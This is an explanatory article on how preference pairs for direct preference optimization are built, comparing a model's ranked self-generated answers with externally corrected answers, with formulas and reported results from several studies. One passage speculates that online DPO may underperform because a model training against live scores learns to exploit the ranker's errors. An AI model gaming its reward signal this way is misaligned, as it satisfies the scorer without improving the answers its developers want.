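# Ranked Self-Generated Samples and External Corrections as Sources of Preference Data

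## What preference data is and two ways to make it

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. The model can then usually give many answers to the same question, some good and some bad. Preference training shifts probability from the bad answers towards the good ones.

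This training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write a pair as a triplet $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen (winning) answer and $y_l$ the rejected (losing) one. The label records only which answer is better, not how good either one is. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a dataset whose chosen answers deserve about 8 out of 10 and whose rejected answers deserve 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen ones more likely.

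So it matters where the two answers come from. A developer can sample several answers from the model and have a ranker (a person or another model) pick a better and a worse one, which makes a self-ranked pair. Or the developer can have a corrector edit a single answer, which makes a corrected pair. Self-ranking is limited to answers the model already produces, while correction can introduce something new, with the drawback that the model might rarely have written the corrected text.

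### How training uses a pair

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works in two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, so that it gives each answer a score predicting human preference, and then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. The second step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

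Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's answers to them, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the model may produce only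 a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the problem above:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one, and since it is a sum over every possible answer, computing it is far too expensive. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The usual model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes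 any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both answers share a prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains of the reward, with the model in training put in the place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss needs only this quantity for the two answers of each pair, so a developer can compute it from the pairs alone:

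$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over them. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

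The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales this push, and it shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly. Before the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is one half. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5, the implicit rewards are 1 apart and the factor is about 0.27. If the chosen answer's log-probability had instead fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's had risen by 5, the factor would be about 0.73.

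The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that this gap can widen when the chosen answer's probability rises and the rejected one's falls, when both rise but the chosen one's rises more, or when both fall but the rejected one's falls more. Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can also lower the chosen one's. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO does lower both. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement.

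DPO is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the stage after supervised fine-tuning, with a separate preference dataset for each of two models.

### One mistake, two pairs

In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Three of the restaurants are in Paris, one is in New York and one is in London. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered that Paris accounts for "only 2 out of 5 restaurants in the table", then counted three in its next point.

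To make a self-ranked pair, a developer could follow the recipe in *SimPO* (2024), a paper on a variant of DPO: sample five answers at temperature 0.8 (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), score all five with a ranking model called PairRM, keep the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and drop the rest. With invented answers and scores, the outcome might look like this:

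| Sample | What the answer contains | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2 of 5", otherwise clear | 0.41 | dropped |
| 2 | "3 of 5", clear | 0.78 | chosen |
| 3 | "3 of 5", rambling | 0.55 | dropped |
| 4 | "2 of 5", then contradicts itself | 0.22 | rejected |
| 5 | "4 of 5" | 0.30 | dropped |

The model wrote every word of both answers. But samples 2 and 4 are separate drafts, so they will differ in order, length and phrasing as well as in the count, and the label applies to all of those differences. This method is close to the original design of DPO, in which Rafailov and colleagues sampled both answers from the reference model and had people label them.

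The corrected pair needs only one sample. The rejected answer is the model's own, which contains "only 2 out of 5", and the chosen answer is the same text with "3 out of 5" in that place. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Up to the wrong number, the two answers have the same tokens in the same context, so those terms cancel in the loss and contribute nothing to the gradient. The number is the first token that affects the loss. The tokens after it are the same in both answers but follow a different number, so their probabilities can differ slightly and their terms cancel only partially.

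Some real corrections are nearly this small. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct a model's image descriptions wherever they did not match the picture. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and 16.5% of the corrections concerned numbers, like the miscounted restaurants. Yu and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to give tokens in corrected segments more weight than unchanged ones.

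Smaller still are the edits of Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. An editor, partly scripted checks and partly the model GPT-5, finds the first point where a reasoning trace breaks an instruction and replaces a span that averages less than two tokens, after which the model itself continues from the repaired text. (They train directly on the replaced tokens and only formulate a DPO version, so their results do not test corrected pairs as such.)

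Other correctors rewrite much more. The revision that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues obtained from GPT-4-turbo fixed the restaurant count, but it also rephrased most of the other sentences and added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", as one might expect from a prompt asking for more clarity and engagement as well as correctness. Across their 32,000 prompts, the tokens common to both answers made up 43.11% of all the distinct tokens in a corrected pair, against 39.06% in a self-ranked pair. They describe the lead of their corrections on this and a second measure as wide, but the lead over self-ranked pairs here is about four points, so two separate drafts by the same model overlap almost as much as a draft and its revision. "Mostly the model's own text" is a fair description of the edits by Yu and Yakovleva and their colleagues, but it overstates how much of the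 draft these revisions keep.

### On-policy as a matter of degree

Researchers often describe the source of an answer in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the "policy". Strictly, on-policy data are samples from the current policy, and they become off-policy as soon as the next update changes it. Almost no DPO dataset meets that standard, since developers usually collect the pairs before training starts. Papers on DPO therefore use the term more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from the current model or a recent checkpoint as on-policy. *SimPO* calls its single round of sampling "closer to" an on-policy setting. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes even methods that collect a new batch after each update as only partially online.

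Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, count an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold $\epsilon$, regardless of who wrote it. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) adopts the same definition, and both papers argue that DPO cannot learn an answer whose probability is close to zero. This definition is more useful than one based on authorship because it applies to text of any origin. But the threshold is awkward because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for any long text. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion, although it is typical of what the model writes.

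Comparisons are easier to interpret than thresholds. If one token in that 100-token answer is replaced by a correction to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, and the rest stays as likely as before, the whole answer becomes 80 times less likely. An answer of the same length by another author, in a style to which the model gives 0.5 per token on average, is less likely than the original by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. These numbers are made up, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values, because the edit is improbable at only one point and the other author's answer is somewhat improbable throughout. On-policy in this sense is a scale, with the model's own samples near one end, light corrections not far from them, heavy rewrites further along and other authors' answers usually further still.

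An answer's place on the scale also depends on the reference model, which the developer can change. When the model that produced a dataset's answers was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference. This makes those answers more probable before DPO begins.

### Two designs that resemble corrections

In the first of these designs, a person or a stronger model answers the prompt from scratch. This answer becomes the chosen one, and the trained model's own answer becomes the rejected one. Like a correction, the new answer brings in knowledge from outside, but it keeps nothing of the model's draft. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built such a set with the same GPT-4-turbo that made their revisions, and the overlap within pairs dropped to 24.35%.

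The second design makes the rejected answer by inserting an error into a good one, often a reference answer from the dataset. Yang and colleagues put two methods for image tasks, POVID and HALVA, in this class. Such a pair can look exactly like a corrected pair, with two nearly identical texts that differ by one mistake, but the model made the mistake in a corrected pair, whereas somebody else invented this one.

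| Kind of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | With the restaurant table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ranked | Model's own sample, ranked best | Model's own sample, ranked worst | Its "3 of 5" draft over its "2 of 5" draft |
| Corrected | Edited version of the model's answer | Model's own answer | "2" edited to "3" |
| Fresh external answer | Written from scratch by someone else | Model's own answer | GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the "2 of 5" draft |
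| Injected error | A good answer, often from the dataset | The same answer with a planted error | A correct answer over a copy that says "4 of 5" |

Many published experiments on "off-policy" or "external" data tested none of the last three kinds. In the following three examples, other models wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on off-policy pairs generated by aya-3B. EuroLLM-9B did worse with these pairs than with its own answers, which the paper attributes to the data's source rather than its quality. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) took its off-policy answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by various models, and relabelled them with PairRM. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) used image data gathered for a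 different series of models.

None of these results shows how a lightly edited answer would have performed. This is easy to miss because Yang and colleagues also call corrections "off-policy". D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained one model separately on self-ranked pairs, corrected pairs, fresh external answers and pairs written wholly by other models, using the same prompts each time, so readers can distinguish the effect of an edit from the effect of a wholly external answer.

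## The case for ranking the model's own answers

After supervised fine-tuning, a model can often answer a question well but still sometimes answers it badly. In the restaurant example, some drafts counted three restaurants in Paris and others counted two. Researchers who favor self-ranked pairs consider this normal. They argue that the model already produces good answers, so training only has to make them more frequent, and that the most direct way to teach this is to compare the model's own good and bad drafts. This requires a ranker that can tell good drafts from bad ones, but doesn't require anyone to write a better answer.

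### From four drafts to one pair

For each prompt, the developer samples N answers from the model, scores them, and pairs a better one with a worse one. The developer then discards unreliable pairs, trains the model on the rest, and can repeat the process with samples from the trained model.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a recent version used to train two models for Japanese and English, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from the supervised fine-tuning data, and each model answered each prompt four times at temperature 1.0. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored every answer in whole numbers, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on a separate set of prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If several answers tied for lowest, the developers kept up to two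 of them as rejected answers.

Three filters followed. A helpfulness pair was kept only if the better answer scored above 6 and the worse answer scored at least 2 points lower. For example, scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4 yield a pair. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 do not, because the best answer scores too low, and neither do scores of 8, 8, 7 and 7, because the gap is too small. For safety pairs, the better answer had to score above 3, with a gap of at least 1.

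The minimum score keeps training from making poor answers more likely just because they beat worse ones. If every sample for a prompt is wrong, the prompt should therefore yield no pair. The minimum gap guards against noisy judging, since a judge that gives an answer 7 could easily give it 8 on a second reading.

The last filter removed pairs in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Judges tend to favor long answers, and DPO can learn any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, including length. The filter is fairly loose, since it would let through a dataset in which every chosen answer was 40% longer than the rejected one.

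The filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. The yield was low when the models reasoned at length. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort and 478 at high effort. Perhaps longer reasoning made the four answers more alike in quality, and so harder for the judge to rank.

Liu and colleagues ran a single round of DPO and did not sample new answers from the resulting models. Their evaluation compares the finished models with earlier and rival models, so it cannot show how much the preference pairs built from the models' own answers contributed. The recipe also uses outside text, because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The models had therefore already learned from the judge's answers before the ranking stage.

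### Which bad answer to reject

Sampling more answers per prompt raises the quality of the best one, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that it eventually makes the trained model worse if the developer keeps pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They tested models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

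To find a better rule, they drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then picked seven answers: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers allow 21 pairings, and they trained four models on each. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two below it, which gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 48.2%. Close pairs did badly, and the figure fell to 34.6% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean.

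A follow-up with 400 samples shows the pattern more clearly. In each row below, the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one.

| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

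Rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean gave the best result in these figures, but only by about a point, and rejecting any answer between there and the mean did nearly as well. Xiao and colleagues call that position crucial, but the large losses are at the extremes. Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the lowest of five random ones. They present the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, it is on average only about 1.2 below, which is still within the range that did nearly as well. That would explain why the rule works. The lowest of four, as in LLM-jp-4, is on average about 1 below, so the simple rule probably did no harm there.

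It is less clear why the lowest-scoring answer makes a poor rejected example. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and their loss curves fit that explanation, since the highest-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best models. Their mathematical explanation is weaker. They argue that the gap in scores grows with the number of samples until the term $\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ in the loss flattens out and no longer provides a training signal. But the DPO loss uses implicit rewards instead of the ranker's scores, and these rewards are zero for both answers when training begins, however large the gap in the ranker's scores.

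A simpler guess is that the worst of 400 answers is an outlier, perhaps garbled or cut short. The model can easily learn to tell it from a good answer, but gains little by doing so because it rarely writes such answers. If that is right, the rejected answer should be a typical failure.

*CroCo* later applied the two-standard-deviation rule to 64 samples per prompt in seven languages. EuroLLM-9B improved on its starting scores in 10 of 14 settings. None of the four training methods compared rejected the lowest-scoring answer, so the result shows that the rule also works in other languages, but not that it is the best rule for them.

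### Ranking without an outside judge

The judge gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the models it scored, but two kinds of ranker avoid the need for such a large judge. The more obvious is self-judging, in which the model scores each of its own answers using a grading prompt. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *SeRA* that this works only if the model follows instructions well enough to grade reliably.

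In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) rank a model's own answers by the implicit reward, a by-product of DPO. DPO trains this reward to be higher for chosen answers than for rejected ones, so it may also rank answers that were not in the training data. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of one new answer from −130 to −122 and lowered that of another from −110 to −113. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change, so with $\beta=0.1$ the rewards are 0.8 and −0.3. The first answer ranks higher, although the second is still far more likely.

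Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO. It samples 16 answers per prompt, pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward, and runs DPO again. The next round computes the implicit reward from the log-probabilities of the newest model and its predecessor. They compared DICE with having the model score its own answers from 0 to 5 and with further training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, reporting length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

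| Source of the pairs | Zephyr-7B, round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | | 18.2% | |
| Original pairs again | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Own samples, self-judging | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Own samples, implicit reward (DICE) | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that self-judging did worse because a six-point scale is too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good. In their check against GPT-4o's labels on 500 pairs, the implicit reward agreed on 69.8%, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. This is a respectable result for a ranker that needs no extra training, though it disagreed with GPT-4o on about three pairs in ten.

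DICE depends heavily on a correction for length. Without one, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character, set to bring the average difference close to zero. For Zephyr trained only on its own samples, the penalty raised the first-round score from 13.3% to 18.9%. The starting model had scored 12.7%, so nearly all of the gain came with the penalty. Doubling the penalty lowered the score to 14.4% and made the answers much shorter.

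Ko and colleagues also rank with the implicit reward, but they use it as a filter too, keeping only the pairs with the widest margins from both the old data and the new samples. This margin measures something different from the one in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, so the two papers' advice does not necessarily conflict. A wide gap in implicit reward mainly indicates that the model already orders the pair with confidence.

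Both methods still depend on some outside judgment. The implicit reward comes from an earlier round of DPO on labeled pairs, and later rounds can collapse if that one went badly. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, which is roughly what one would expect, since the ranker can extend the first labels to new answers but cannot add information beyond them.

### Why the model's own text might teach it more

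The first argument is that when the model wrote the rejected answer, DPO lowers the probability of something users would actually see. With a rejected answer from another model, DPO may be lowering the probability of text that the trained model would not have produced anyway. Ko and colleagues add that a model can overfit to feedback on such text without getting any feedback on its own answers.

The chosen answer also matters, because training cannot make every answer likely enough for the model to give it often. *P²-DPO* argues that when the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability near zero, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in that answer's implicit reward becomes very large, and the factor that scales the gradient vanishes. As stated, this cannot be right at the start of training, because the ratio is then one, however small the two probabilities are.

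The optimal solution $\pi^*$ gives firmer support for ranking the model's own answers. It multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so with $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to its rivals. This more than offsets the gap for a one-word correction that starts out 80 times less likely than the model's own answer, but falls far short for another author's answer that starts out $10^{20}$ times less likely. The argument is therefore strong against fresh external answers but has hardly any force against light edits.

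Sampling from the model also keeps the preference data current. As training changes the model, a fixed set of pairs becomes less like what it writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most thorough remedy, online DPO, which draws and ranks new answers at every training step. A model does the ranking, so this can continue without human labelers. Answers that were rare in one round also become common after it, so the next batch of samples can include better ones.

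The results for Zephyr in the table above fit this argument. Zephyr fell to 5.0% after a second round on the original pairs. It kept improving on fresh samples ranked by the implicit reward, and fell by only about a point when it judged the samples itself. But the original pairs were stale and the model had also seen them before, and the experiment cannot separate these two problems. Llama-3 also did not show a similar collapse.

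The samples may not need to be generated during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* notes that a judge inside the training loop adds to the cost, and describes a compromise in which the developer generates a batch of answers before training starts or resumes. *CroCo* compared the two approaches on Danish tasks. Pairs made in advance raised the score by about 0.6 points, whereas online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. This result is suggestive at most, because the online version had only 16 samples per prompt instead of 64 and the comparison covered one language. Online DPO may have done worse because a model training against live scores learns to exploit the ranker's errors.

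### Tests of the view

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early and systematic case for this approach in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. To study when training on samples from the current model helps, they began with a toy problem that has ten-token answers and exactly known rewards. In one version, the starting model often gave the best answers, and in the other, it seldom did. Smaller and fresher batches of samples helped in both, but stale samples did much less harm when the best answers were already common.

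The same thing happened with language models trained to control the length of their answers. Fresher samples brought faster progress when the goal was the shortest possible answer, which was far from the models' usual length, but made almost no difference when the goal was the average length of the existing answers. Fresh samples also worked better in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for preference training.

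Those experiments used other training methods, mostly forms of reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues then tried DPO on pairs of the current model's samples, ranked by a reward model. On the length problems, this beat both DPO on fixed pairs and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, except when the target was the average length and all the methods did about equally well.

These results are interesting because the reward model had learned from the same fixed pairs that ordinary DPO used. Ranking fresh samples therefore added no human judgments and only applied the existing ones to the model's current answers.

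Two other findings in the paper limit the case. PPO did about as well with eight gradient steps on each batch as with one, so a method that corrects for stale samples can tolerate some staleness. Using the model's own samples also did not prevent likelihood displacement. DPO lowered the probability of both answers on AlpacaFarm, where the starting model had written them. It raised the chosen answer's probability on UltraFeedback, where other models had written the answers, although the model trained there was also larger. Tajwar and colleagues think that greater differences between the two answers in UltraFeedback may have helped.

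None of these tests included a corrected answer. On AlpacaFarm, even the fixed pairs were samples from the starting model, so the test compared the model's old answers with its new ones. The tests support resampling as the model changes, but they provide little evidence about whether an edited answer would have been worse.

Later work has narrowed the claim further. Sun and colleagues trained several models on either the models' own ranked answers or ready-made ones from UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers but only to 27.7% with the ready-made ones. Zephyr gained more from the ready-made answers, rising from 8.1% to 20.8%, compared with 13.7% with its own. The small model Phi-2 fell from 5.8% to 4.2% with its own answers, though a change that small could be partly noise.

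Sun and colleagues explain this by the stage a model has reached. A weak model seldom produces an answer worth choosing, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it has learned from them, its own samples become better training data. Zephyr followed this pattern. After a first round on the ready-made answers, it reached 33.3% with a second round on its own answers, compared with 23.8% with a second round on more ready-made ones. Quality alone does not seem to explain the early difference, because higher-rated but less varied answers from Llama-3 had helped the untrained Zephyr no more than its own did.

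They also propose a quick check before training. The ranker compares the model's answers with the available outside answers to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. This picked the better source in most of their experiments. It failed for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own answers once. The model's own answers won the comparison again, but training on them raised the score by only 5.5 points, while training on the outside answers raised it by 8.5.

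## The case for correcting the model's answers

If all four drafts about the restaurant table put two restaurants in Paris, a ranker can only choose the clearest of four wrong answers, or a filter will drop the prompt. Researchers who favor corrected pairs think the model most needs help with prompts like this. They argue that if someone can see what is wrong with a draft, it makes more sense to correct it and train on the correction than to keep sampling and hope for a draft without the mistake.

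### From a flawed draft to a pair

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their version CLAIR, short for contrastive learning from AI revisions. They give GPT-4-turbo a prompt and the model's answer, and tell it to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. GPT-4-turbo must reason about what to change before it writes, copy every part that needs no correction, and give no hint that the new version is a revision. Without that last instruction, the model in training might learn to open its answers with "Here is the corrected version".

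Two simple checks discarded revisions that were in the wrong format or whose length had changed too much, which usually meant that GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. Neither check tested whether a revision was correct. About 29,000 pairs remained from 32,000 prompts.

They measured how small the changes were by the share of tokens common to both answers and by the edit distance, which is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.

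| Pairs | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected (CLAIR) | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| Self-ranked | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo over the model's own | 24.35% | 1,607 |
| Both answers by other models | 18.05% | 1,203 |

Edit distance gives much the same result as token overlap. Turning a draft into its revision takes over 1,100 character changes, only 12% fewer than turning one self-ranked draft into another. Both measures are crude, since overlap ignores word order and edit distance grows with answer length. The effect of length may explain why the pairs with the least overlap have a lower edit distance than self-ranked pairs. As in the restaurant example, a request for clarity and engagement encourages changes well beyond the error.

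A narrower instruction should therefore give narrower edits. In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried such an instruction on a Chinese dataset of supportive conversations about everyday distress. A judge model scored replies on up to five qualities: whether they addressed what the user had said, acknowledged the user's feelings, gave feasible advice, sounded mature and used natural Chinese. For each flawed reply, the rewriting model received one target quality and a note on the defect. It had to repair that quality alone, add no new facts, keep the reply's role in the conversation and stay close to the original length. The 1,849 rejected replies averaged 46 characters and the chosen ones 44, so training on them should not simply teach the model to write longer replies.

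Limiting a correction to one quality does not keep the edit small. In one example, a student has studied all week, done badly in an exam and doesn't want to talk to anyone. The rejected reply recommends listing the wrong answers and resetting the study plan. The chosen reply acknowledges the week of work and says it makes sense to be upset. The correction repairs only the lack of acknowledgment, but it removes the advice and keeps hardly any of the original words.

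The rule also leaves known faults in place. In 55.81% of the pairs, the judge had found three weak qualities, so a rewriter that followed its instructions would have left two uncorrected. DPO teaches the model little about a fault that both answers share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such targeted repairs may cover a narrower range of preferences than open-ended comparisons.

### Annotators, stronger models and users

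The early examples relied on paid annotators. For *RLHF-V* in 2023, Yu and colleagues had people correct the answers that Muffin, an image model, gave to about 1,400 prompts. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and attributes such as color for 10.0%. This task suits human correctors because they can check each statement against the image. Training on the corrections cut the model's hallucination rate by about a third.

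Meta combined correction with ranking. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two answers from different models and then improved the better one, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. For part of the data, this produced three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Because the edit started from the better draft, it improved on the best available answer instead of repairing a typical failure. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta wanted larger differences in quality rather than minimal contrasts.

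When Meta trained the model to use tools such as a search engine, annotators usually chose between two messages and edited one only if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. This matters in a task with several steps, where one bad search query can spoil the later steps. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that annotators would have less to edit.

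People are slow at editing answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) consider human editing too demanding to scale, and instead have people mark the faulty passages for the model to rewrite. A stronger model can revise tens of thousands of answers, but its mistakes and stylistic habits carry over into the chosen answers.

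Users can also correct the model's answers. People who ask a model for an email or some code often edit the draft before using it, and the software can record both versions. Nobody has to pay them, and they know what they wanted. But they are trying to finish their own work, not to produce training data, so they may stop when the text is good enough or make changes for reasons that can't be inferred from the prompt.

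### What a correction can teach

Supporters first argue that correcting an answer guarantees that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. When two long answers are ranked instead, they often have different strengths, and Yu and colleagues found that annotators often could not agree on which was better overall. Even when annotators agree, both answers may be wrong. If two descriptions of a photo both misread a clock, ranking them doesn't provide the correct time. A correction does, and it leaves the rest of the answer as good as before.

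That holds only if the correction is right and fits the rest of the answer. Suppose a corrector changes "2 out of 5" to "3 out of 5" but leaves a later sentence that calls the Paris restaurants a minority. The new version contradicts itself. CH-Wang and colleagues raise this problem for partly revised answers, which may be worse than the originals.

The next argument is about what the label refers to. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

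$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the behavior people prefer, such as describing the picture correctly. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature such as a favorite phrase that tends to appear in chosen answers but isn't the reason people chose them. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. The equation sorts differences into these kinds, and nobody computes its terms. Random variation makes the model need more examples to find the pattern, while a shallow bias can teach it the wrong pattern. A small correction removes most of both kinds of difference.

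This is a good argument for light human edits, but a weaker one for heavy rewrites by a model. Two drafts by the same model differ in wording mostly at random, apart from whatever the ranker favors. If GPT-4-turbo rewrites every chosen answer, its style appears in all the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones. Such a dataset may have less random variation than a self-ranked one but more bias toward surface features.

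To give corrected tokens their extra weight, Yu and colleagues replaced the log-probability of an answer in the DPO loss with a weighted average,

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\log p_i+\gamma\sum_{i\in c}\log p_i\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it, $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ was 5. In an answer with 60 unchanged and 5 corrected tokens, the corrected ones have 29% of the weight instead of 8%. The untested DPO loss that Yakovleva and colleagues propose goes further by treating everything before the mistake as part of the prompt and comparing only the original span with its replacement.

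Finally, a corrector can supply answers the model rarely or never samples. If 1% of a model's drafts contain the right count, five drafts have about a 5% chance of including it and 64 drafts have only a 47% chance, whereas a corrector needs only one draft. If the model lacks the relevant fact altogether, more sampling will not help. CH-Wang and colleagues compare ranking to Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, and revision to Lamarck's theory, in which individuals adapt and pass on what they acquire.

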